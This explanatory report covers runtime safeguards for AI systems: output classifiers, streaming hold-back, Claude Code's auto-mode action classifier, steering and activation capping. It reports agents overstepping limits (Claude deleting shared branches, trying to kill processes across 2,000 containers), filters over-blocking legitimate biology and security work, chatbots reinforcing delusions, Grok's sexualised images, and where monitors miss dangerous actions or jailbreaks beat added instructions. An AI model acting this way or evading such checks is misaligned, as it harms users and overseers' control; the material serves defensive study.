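| GPT-6 Astra | Topic classifiers | Safety reasoner | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini | Probe on the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash, if the probe is uncertain | Cyberattacks |
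| Reflection AI's probe for Beam | Probe | None | Cyberattacks |

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. SC Media reported at the time that the cybersecurity filter first screens the model's activations and then uses a classifier to make the final decision. Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model, so a false positive usually results in a weaker answer rather than no answer.

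These filters trigger much more often than the one on Sonnet 4.5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the switch happens in under 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges, and the true figure may be well below 5%. Still, Anthropic chose to block much more with Fable 5, including a lot of legitimate work.

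Biology was the extreme case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In August this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People can now ask about symptoms or lab results, but the filter still blocks work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which leaves the model unsuitable for professional drug research.

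In cybersecurity, the filter is meant to block ransomware and other malware. It also blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems, because it cannot verify that the user has permission. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some harmless requests that are close to prohibited ones, and calls this a "safety margin". Debugging and fixing known flaws are meant to be allowed, but the margin sometimes blocks them too.

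Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so the finding does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

Companies have good reason to use their most elaborate filters on weapons and cyberattacks, because the possible damage is enormous and an attacker usually needs many correct answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues give an example that assumes an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps in a row is 0.6%. A filter that misses more than half of the individual questions could therefore still stop most such projects, though real attackers can retry and look up missing steps elsewhere.

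The same reasoning does not apply to a message that encourages suicide. The categories in the table do not include self-harm or threats against a particular person, so these filters would not have screened for the danger in conversations like Adam Raine's. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter also does not cover fraud that involves no hacking. Companies have to deal with these harms through the model's training, separate classifiers and human review.

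## Holding output back until it is checked

A classifier can prevent harm from a reply only if it flags the reply before anyone uses it. The company decides how long to hold the output for this check. Holding text delays the reader by a few seconds, and a product that skips the wait can still remove a harmful reply from the screen. But nobody can reliably take back a picture that has spread in public or undo a command that an AI agent has already run.

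### Three release policies

The most cautious policy is to generate the whole reply and check it before showing it. Microsoft adds its own filters to the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service. Its *Content filtering overview* explains that when a developer requests a reply without streaming and the filters flag it, the developer normally receives no text, though part of a long reply occasionally gets through.

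A product that streams its replies can hold back a short stretch of text, check it, release it and move on to the next. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes this as the default for streamed replies on Azure. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the same default in its Bedrock service, and its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this synchronous mode. The reader sees the reply arrive in blocks that have already passed the filter.

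Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, which shows text immediately while the filter runs. If the filter finds a problem, the service stops sending text, but the reader has already seen part of the response. Azure sends its warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or roughly 170 English words. Microsoft advises developers to make their applications remove or cover text already displayed. Bedrock can't mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, in this mode.

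Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Product type is only a rough guide to risk, since a teenager in distress may well be using a writing assistant.

When Microsoft announced the asynchronous mode, which lets customers show text before it is checked, it said they would need approval because some harmful text might get through (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). Microsoft now offers the mode to all customers, with much the same warning.

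Defaults matter because many developers never change them. NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safeguards to chatbots has the opposite default from Azure's. When a developer switches on checks for streamed replies, the user receives each block of text before the check runs unless the developer also changes one setting, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*.

Holding text back also does not guarantee that it is checked. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft sends the reply unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. This keeps applications running during a fault. A developer who would rather show nothing than unchecked text has to write code that looks for the error and withholds the reply.

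### Calculating delay and exposure

The wait before the first text appears is:

delay = tokens held back / tokens per second + time for the check

If a model generates 50 tokens a second, holding back 100 tokens delays the reply by two seconds. Microsoft estimates that the check itself adds 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point at which a filter runs. The reader waits only for the first block, because 100 tokens is about 75 words, which takes 18 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, and the next block is ready two seconds after the first.

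If the product shows text at once, the cost is exposure instead of delay:

words exposed = 0.75 × (tokens needed to recognise the harm + tokens by which the check lags)

A check that runs 100 tokens behind the model can let about 75 words of harmful text reach the reader, even if the classifier recognises the harm from the first harmful token. Classifiers usually need more text than that. If this one needs 40 tokens, the model has written 140 tokens of the harmful passage by the time the product stops, and the reader has received about 105 words of it.

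A short hold can also fail when the classifier is slow to recognize harmful text. Suppose the product checks blocks of 100 tokens and a harmful passage begins 20 tokens before the end of one. Those 20 tokens are too few for the classifier to flag the block, so the product releases it, and the reader sees about 15 harmful words before the classifier stops the next block. If harmful passages are equally likely to begin anywhere in a block, the reader sees about six harmful words on average.

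| Policy | First text appears after | Harmful words shown |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole 500-token reply | 10.1 seconds | 0 |
| Check blocks of 100 tokens | 2.1 seconds | 0 to 29, about 6 on average |
| Show at once, with a check that lags by 100 tokens | Almost no time | About 105 |

The table assumes a classifier that needs 40 tokens, takes 0.1 seconds and eventually catches the harm. If the classifier never catches it, all three policies show the whole reply.

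With a streaming classifier, the product could close the gap at the end of a block by releasing each token only after the model has written 100 more. The initial delay would still be two seconds, but a classifier that needs 40 tokens to detect a harmful passage would stop the reply before any of that passage appeared.

Larger blocks mean a longer wait but fewer checks. NVIDIA's default of 200 tokens means a four-second wait at this speed, and three checks for a 500-token reply. For agents on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default at 50 characters, about eight words. That takes a quarter of a second to write, but the same reply needs about 44 checks, which adds computation. Eight words on their own also give the filter very little to judge. NVIDIA's toolkit reduces this problem by giving the filter the last 50 tokens of the previous block along with each new one.

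Faster models make holding text back more attractive. At Celeris-1's 1,581 tokens a second, a product could check a whole 500-token reply and still show it in under half a second. If it instead showed text while a 0.1-second check ran in the background, the check would fall 158 tokens behind, and users could see nearly 120 unchecked words.

### Delaying only suspicious replies

OpenAI holds replies back only in some cases so that not everyone has to wait. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra automated check may run before users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex get a response. In June 2026, the notice in Codex read "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". The response continues if it passes the check; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

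A single request or response can trigger the check, and so can many recent requests that OpenAI's software rated as risky. In the second case, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from the account to certain models, which could delay even requests that have nothing to do with biology or hacking. The June version of the page described a button for retrying with a faster, less capable model that did not use the extra check.

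OpenAI tells developers that delayed streaming, in which the check runs before any text appears, is an early, mild measure against a user who may be breaking its rules. If a check added eight seconds to one reply in 100, the average delay would be 0.08 seconds, compared with ten seconds if every 500-token reply were held back. As with any two-stage filter, a harmful reply that the first stage misses gets no extra check.

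### What removing text can undo

Removing text from the screen protects some people better than others. It works well for someone reading from the beginning, because people read much more slowly than a model writes. Suppose a harmful passage begins at the 200th token, or near the 150th word, and the product removes it at the 340th token, 6.8 seconds into the reply. Someone reading at 250 words a minute has reached only about the 28th word by then, so they never read the harmful passage.

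If the reply is harmful from its first word, the product removes it after 2.8 seconds. By then the same person has read about a dozen words, which is enough for a cruel remark. Someone who wants a technical procedure can record the screen and keep all 105 words. Removal is therefore more useful against harm that a reader comes across by accident than against someone trying to collect dangerous information.

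Whether partial text is kept also depends on the developer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a classifier may stop Claude partway through a reply, and tells developers to discard any partial text. If the developer has set up an automatic retry with another Claude model and the request is streamed, the text already sent remains and the second model continues from it. Without streaming, Anthropic's service leaves out the partial text and the second model starts again from the beginning.

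Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the exchange that triggered a refusal, or to clear the conversation history. Otherwise Claude will keep refusing, even if the user has moved on to a harmless subject.

### Grok and images of real people

Removal is much less effective when the output is an image of someone other than the user. According to Newswav, the social network X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photos of real people, including by undressing them or posing them sexually. Many people asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the clothing of women and children, and it posted the results publicly from its X account.

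The New York Times (2026) found that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, or over five a second. It produced 311,762 in the nine days before Musk posted pictures Grok had made of him in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's body. These totals cover all the images Grok posted on X, including harmless ones.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 Grok images and judged 65% of them to be sexualised. From this it estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the number showing children at about 23,000 over 11 days. Both totals are extrapolations, but even a large error would leave far more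 images than staff could have reviewed one by one.

X imposed limits in stages. On 8 January it restricted image generation on the social network to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images but did not address what those users could request. The separate Grok app still generated pictures without a subscription the next day, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, 16 days after the feature appeared, X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction also applied to paying users, according to the announcement quoted in ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok*.

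The limits on X had some effect. In AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), about half of the Grok images sampled from late December showed people in minimal clothing, compared with fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Grok's own website and app could still produce much more explicit pictures.

Checking each picture before posting it would have delayed users only slightly. People can start reading a text while the model writes the rest, but a picture is usually of no use until it is complete, so the product can check it at that point. A check would also have needed a rule against these pictures. Two-thirds of the images in the sample were sexualised, which occasional classifier errors are unlikely to explain. More likely, Grok's rules allowed most of them, in which case a longer hold alone would have changed nothing.

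Once the pictures were public, removal was slow and incomplete, and the people in them had no say in what happened. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open the image. Deleting both the post and the image would not have removed copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere.

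### Checking an agent's action before it runs

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software. To delete a file, for example, it writes a tool call, a short instruction that a program then executes. The call is only text until the program runs it, so the product can discard it before then without consequences. Afterwards the file may be gone, so a safeguard can't rely on correcting the call later, as it can with text shown to a user.

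Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or change to a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them carefully. Auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, which is meant to stop actions like one in Anthropic's records. A user had asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and Claude deleted branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

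Whether an action has to wait for a check depends partly on how easily someone could undo it. Auto mode lets Claude read files without a classifier check because reading changes nothing. It also lets Claude edit files inside the project without one, because developers can review those changes through version control, which records earlier versions. The classifier checks most other actions before they run, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

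The classifier's fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, which might lead the classifier to allow a dangerous action. They also don't receive the contents of files or web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

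| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action.

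A false positive does less harm here than in a chat because Claude receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product prompts the user to decide what to do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human approval. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, which might explain part of the gap between them and auto mode, but probably not all of it.

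Auto mode seems to do worse when the user's instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used four routine tasks, such as restarting a service or cancelling a job, with some instructions more specific than others. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went too far, or 81%. Some of those 142 actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of the ones that did. The test used an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model did much of the grading, so the exact figure should be read with some caution.

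Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In one case inside the company, auto mode flagged Claude's commands before they ran. Claude had tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers, the isolated units in which programs run, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

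## Steering a reply instead of stopping it

Blocking a harmful reply protects the user from its contents but leaves them without an answer, which can be bad for someone who has just told a chatbot that they want to die. A provider can instead steer the reply by changing what the model writes next while letting the reply continue.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that in a conversation about self-harm, ChatGPT should not explain how to do it, but should acknowledge the person's feelings and direct them to help. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, partly so that Claude does not refuse to engage or misread what the user intends.

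Sometimes a refusal would make little sense because the user has not asked for anything dangerous. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. They need a reply that explains the danger of sleep deprivation and suggests rest. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity.

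Many borderline questions have a safe answer. Someone who asks which cleaning products react dangerously can learn what to keep apart without learning how to produce a toxic gas. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such "safe completions", which may be partial or general where the details could cause harm.

A drawback of steering is that users may never find out it has happened, whereas they can see when a product has blocked a reply.

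### Adding instructions or switching models

The simplest way to steer a model is to change the text it reads, as Anthropic does when it adds instructions to Claude's system prompt. One added sentence can affect every token the model generates after it.

Anthropic also steers Claude when Claude uses screenshots to operate a computer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, classifiers check for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in material the model will read. If they detect a possible injection, they steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation before acting. After a false positive, the user has to answer one extra question. But a model isn't guaranteed to follow an added instruction, and a successful jailbreak may override it.

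OpenAI can also pass the message to a different model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to send conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said OpenAI had begun testing the system. The switch is temporary and applies to individual messages, and users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT.

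Added instructions and routing are the two kinds of steering known to have been used in major chatbots, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations. That update changed ChatGPT's default model, so the figure does not measure routing.

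Routing also depends on software detecting distress, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding text partway through replies from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens while a classifier checks the reply after every 20 new ones. If the classifier finds harm, the system deletes the 40 held tokens and asks the model to criticise what it wrote, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This self-criticism replaces the deleted text, and the model continues from there. The system can repeat this up to five times.

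On BeaverTails, a benchmark for safety and quality, 4.5% of the steered replies were harmful, compared with 12.3% in a pilot run without steering. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the steered replies above its own in 56% of comparisons. In the pilot run, unsteered replies that needed no correction scored 64.5%. Steering therefore seems to reduce quality somewhat, though the two scores may not cover the same replies.

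Users waited for only 57 tokens on average, or 1.1 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The initial hold accounted for 40 of those tokens, so most replies cannot have needed any correction.

### Changing the odds of the next token

A provider can also leave the text alone and change the probabilities from which the software draws each token. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, combine the model's own probabilities with a safety score:

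new probability = p × exp(λ × V) / Z

- *p* is the model's original probability for the token.
- *V* is the token's safety score. Here it runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely the finished reply is to be safe if the model chooses this token and then continues as usual.
- *λ* sets the strength of the steering. At 0, nothing changes.
- *Z* is the sum of p × exp(λ × V) over all the candidate tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

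The safety score corresponds to the expected harm that StreamGuard predicts. To train a scorer, developers can have the model write many replies and have a judge rate each finished reply. The scorer then learns to predict a reply's rating from every partial version of it.

The formula balances safety against staying close to the original model. Mudgal and colleagues proved that it gives the only set of probabilities that maximises λ times the gain in expected safety, minus a penalty for departing from the model's own probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

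Suppose a user describes being humiliated by a colleague, and the reply so far is "Since you are this angry with him, you should". The table shows three candidate tokens with invented probabilities and scores.

| Next token | Original probability | Safety score | Formula, λ = 3 | Formula, λ = 10 | Cutoff at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| confront | 50% | 0.7 | 46% | 18% | 62.5% |
| wait | 30% | 0.9 | 51% | 82% | 37.5% |
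| hurt | 20% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.02% | 0% |

With λ at 3, the calculation for "hurt" is 0.2 × exp(3 × 0.1) = 0.27. The same calculation gives 4.08 for "confront" and 4.46 for "wait". The total is 8.82, and 0.27 is 3% of that.

Raising λ to 10 almost eliminates "hurt", but it also cuts "confront" from 50% to 18%. "Confront" could easily have led to sensible advice about talking to the colleague. The formula changes the odds between harmless options as well as between harmless and harmful ones.

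The last column shows an alternative from *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026). The method excludes tokens that score below a threshold and keeps the relative odds of the rest, so "confront" remains more likely than "wait". In practice, the software draws a candidate token, checks its score and tries another if the score is too low. If every candidate in a batch scores too low, it uses the one with the highest score.

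A cutoff also makes it possible to limit how often the filter disturbs replies that would have been safe anyway. If the safety scores were perfect, the share of safe replies affected would be at most:

c / (1 − c) × the average of (1 − s) / s

Here *c* is the threshold, *s* is the chance that the unsteered model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over the safe replies. If *s* is 90% for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe replies, and a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 3%. Real scores contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold by testing it on replies already labelled safe.

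They tested the filter with small open models on three sets of prompts. The share of harmful replies fell from 16% to 6.5% on the first set, from 24% to 6.5% on the second and from 14% to 7.5% on the third. Steering with the exponential formula lowered the share to 9.5%, 20.5% and 11.5%, but with a λ of only 0.2, the weakest setting in their main experiments.

Einbinder and colleagues got these results, however, with thresholds that let the filter alter up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies. An altered reply can be as good as the original, and they found that the filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as earlier methods or better. Still, a company that wanted to leave most ordinary replies untouched would need a lower threshold and would probably see a smaller safety gain. Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the scorer's training data and graded the final replies, so a different judge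 might find less improvement.

Hu and colleagues show how much damage constant steering can do. They tested contrastive decoding, which takes a second model prompted to be harmful and subtracts its token scores from the main model's, so that tokens the harmful model scores highly become less likely. They first applied this to every token, then only after their classifier had flagged a reply and the software had deleted the held text.

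| Method | When it acts | Harmful replies | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding at full strength | At every token | 6.6% | About 0 |
| Contrastive decoding at full strength | After a flag | 4.6% | 49.6 |
| Self-criticism | After a flag | 4.5% | 56.0 |

The harmful model also gives high scores to correct grammar and ordinary words, which is probably why subtracting its scores everywhere ruined the text. Waiting for a flag before subtracting them restored most of the quality and reduced harm. Self-criticism after a flag was no safer than contrastive decoding, but it produced better replies and did not need a second language model to supply token scores.

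None of these ways of changing token probabilities is known to run in a major chatbot.

### Adding a direction to the model's activations

Activation steering intervenes earlier, in the calculations that produce the token probabilities. Software adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector or direction, to the activations at one or more layers:

h′ = h + α × v

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the direction, *α* is the strength and *h′* is the steered result.

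*AlphaSteer* (2025) explains how researchers find a direction for refusal. They run the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, average the activations for each group, and subtract the answered average from the refused average. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the refused prompts average (3, 1) and the answered prompts average (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 1 to a prompt's activations of (1, 2) gives (3, 1), where the model usually refuses.

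Adding this direction to every prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests too. In an example from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a steered model would not even name two countries that use the euro. They solved this with a condition vector, a direction that represents a kind of request, such as hate speech:

h′ = h + f × α × v

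The software measures how closely the activations match the condition vector. If the match passes a threshold, *f* is 1 and the software adds the refusal direction for the rest of the reply. Otherwise *f* is 0 and nothing changes. The condition vector therefore works like a probe. A developer can also reverse the rule, for example to make a legal assistant refuse anything not about legal advice.

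Later work at Anthropic applied the idea to a model's character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Researchers derive each vector from descriptions of a trait and can use it to detect the trait or change its strength.

Lu and colleagues looked for a single direction in a chatbot's activations that represents its normal, helpful character. They had three open models play 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For each model, they then subtracted the average activation across all the roles from the average for its normal replies. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual character.

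In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The further the models had moved along the axis, the more often they went on to answer a harmful question. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, and a model can also play another character harmlessly.

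To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

The product *h · v* is the model's current position along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *τ* is 10 and *v* has a length of 1. At position 7, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the software adds 3 × *v*, which raises the position to 10. At position 12, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the software leaves the activations unchanged.

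The researchers tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak that told the model to play a compliant character. The best settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results may be partly inflated because the settings were chosen using the same tests. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave more than a quarter of them successful.

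The results most relevant to chatbot users come from Lu and colleagues, who replayed troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea without capping, but with capping and the same user messages, it identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, a user came to believe that they were uncovering an AI's hidden consciousness, and Qwen without capping replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped version expressed doubt and stopped encouraging the belief.

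These are individual cases with invented users, so they do not show how often capping would help real people. They do suggest that capping could guard against harms that weapons filters do not cover. Lu and colleagues see the use of capping in a product as an open challenge, and they did not test it on the largest commercial models.

Any steering method for people in distress has to work over many messages. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be dismissive, then steered it towards compassion. A second copy of the model played a distressed user for ten turns in each of 40 conversations.

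Steering every token by the same amount restored compassion, but the replies became more repetitive and less coherent as the conversation continued. It also lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability. Herbster and colleagues then steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dismissive side of a boundary. This also restored compassion, but it kept the replies coherent, caused less repetition and largely preserved the model's abilities. As with contrastive decoding, most of the damage came from intervening on tokens that didn't need it.

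Other researchers have found that prompting or further training works better than activation steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the choice of layer and the examples used to find the steering direction. They also acknowledge evidence that steering one trait can unintentionally change others. Because of that risk, a company that can prompt or retrain its own model would need to compare the methods directly before choosing steering.

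### Training a model to back out of a bad start

Developers can also train the model itself to detect when its reply is becoming harmful. Interest in this approach grew after researchers found in 2024 that ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) explains that a trained model relies mainly on openings such as "I cannot" to refuse. If an attacker makes the reply begin with "Sure", the model is likely to continue with the harmful answer.

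*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) proposed training a model to produce a special reset token when it detects that its partial reply is unsafe, and then to start again. The unsafe text remains in the model's context, which can help it write a safer second version. Once the reply is complete, software removes everything up to and including the reset token.

Starting again is wasteful when the problem is small. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes several pages and then one toxic phrase. It proposes letting the model go back to any point and replace only the harmful part, but the model has to repeat the harmful passage before rewriting it.

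*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) removed that repetition. Its model outputs the type of harm and the number of tokens to retract, then continues with safe text. If it writes six harmless sentences and then a 30-token insult, it can retract those 30 tokens and keep the six sentences.

Training had two stages. Sel and colleagues first took good answers and inserted harmful passages at random points where they fitted the context. The model learned to retract the passage and continue with the original answer. It then practised on its own replies while another language model awarded points:

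| What the model did | Points |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply with no correction | 1 |
| Retracted harmful text and continued well | 1 |
| Retracted harmful text but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Retracted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left harmful text in place | −1 |

The penalty for retracting harmless text discourages unnecessary corrections. A failed correction brings a smaller penalty than no correction, which still encourages the model to attempt one when it is uncertain how to continue.

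Sel and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Harmful replies fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. In a harder test, attackers inserted malicious text after a harmless beginning, and their success rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points in the two models they checked.

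Circuit breakers, an earlier method, disrupt the model's internal activations when it is about to produce harmful output. With them, 17–21% of the LMSYS replies were still harmful. They also produced incoherent text when triggered, whereas a model that backtracks can still give the user a useful answer.

Most of the improvement came from the ability to retract text. When Sel and colleagues prevented one trained model from using the retraction command, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% before any of this training. Blocking the command only in the middle of replies raised the rate to 7%, so early corrections prevented many of the harmful replies, but later ones also helped.

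The evidence on usefulness is less complete. Exam questions can show that a model is still able to do mathematics, but they rarely cause it to retract a harmless passage. Ordinary questions about medicines, crime fiction or computer security would be a more informative test, because a false positive there could remove the detail the user wanted.

Backtracking also depends on the product's software, because the model only issues the command to delete text and the software has to carry it out. A streaming product therefore has to hold back the latest part of the reply. If it holds back 40 tokens and the model retracts 60, the user has already seen the first 20 of those. Someone who runs the model at home without that software would see the whole harmful passage, followed by the command to remove it.

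## Monitoring whole conversations and repeated use

A conversation can do harm even if every reply in it would pass a classifier, so conversation-level monitoring looks for patterns across messages. A chatbot may praise a user's theory a little more each day until he believes he has made a historic discovery, or it may become the only company a lonely person wants. A user may return to the same grudge night after night, or split a dangerous task into questions that each look like homework.

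*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users and found that mental-health risk typically built up over several turns. Real cases can last far longer. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 per person, so a monitor that started afresh with each conversation would miss most of the history. The logs show what serious cases look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are because many participants came from a support group and others from news coverage.

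Software cannot measure the harm itself, because the same affectionate reply may amuse one user and deepen another's isolation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) therefore looks for eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to harm. These include claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake, presenting itself as better than human company and promising to agree regardless of the evidence. A two-stage filter checks each reply for these behaviours. Its precision averaged 86% and its recall 76% across the eight.

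The classifiers score only the chatbot's side of the conversation. That works for delusion and dependence, where the chatbot's behaviour is part of the problem. But it would do little to detect someone planning an attack, because the replies that person receives may be ordinary.

### How weak signals add up

A message that proves little by itself can still change the odds. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning violence, and a certain kind of angry message is twice as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. Each of these messages then doubles the odds:

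odds after n messages = starting odds × 2^n

The starting odds are 1 to 9,999. After ten messages they are 1,024 to 9,999, a probability of about 9%. After fifteen messages they are 32,768 to 9,999, or about 77%.

The calculation assumes that messages are independent within each group of users, so that one angry message does not make the next more likely. Real messages are not independent, because they share causes. A crime novelist who asks about one stabbing will probably ask about another, so the tenth question adds almost no information to the first.

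Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning violence, and one in 100 has a harmless reason, such as writing a novel, to send the same kind of messages just as often. The harmless users then outnumber the dangerous ones 100 to 1, and a monitor cannot tell them apart by seeing more messages of that kind.

| Angry messages | Probability of planned violence if messages are independent | Probability if 1 user in 100 has a harmless reason |
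|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 77% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.0% |

In the last column, the probability never rises much above 1%, however long the conversation goes on. To raise it further, the monitor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a real address or a date.

To measure how strongly such signals cluster, Akpinar and colleagues ran their classifiers on 705 conversations from DelusionEval, a collection drawn from the people Moore and colleagues studied. After the classifiers flagged a behaviour in one reply, they flagged it in the next reply at 3.6 to 7.3 times that behaviour's overall rate. (The analysis left out one of the eight behaviours because it was too rare.) Some of this clustering probably comes from a few conversations that were troubling throughout. Either way, five flags in a row are better evidence than a single flag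 but much weaker evidence than five independent ones. Akpinar and colleagues regard the clustering as a reason to track flags over time.

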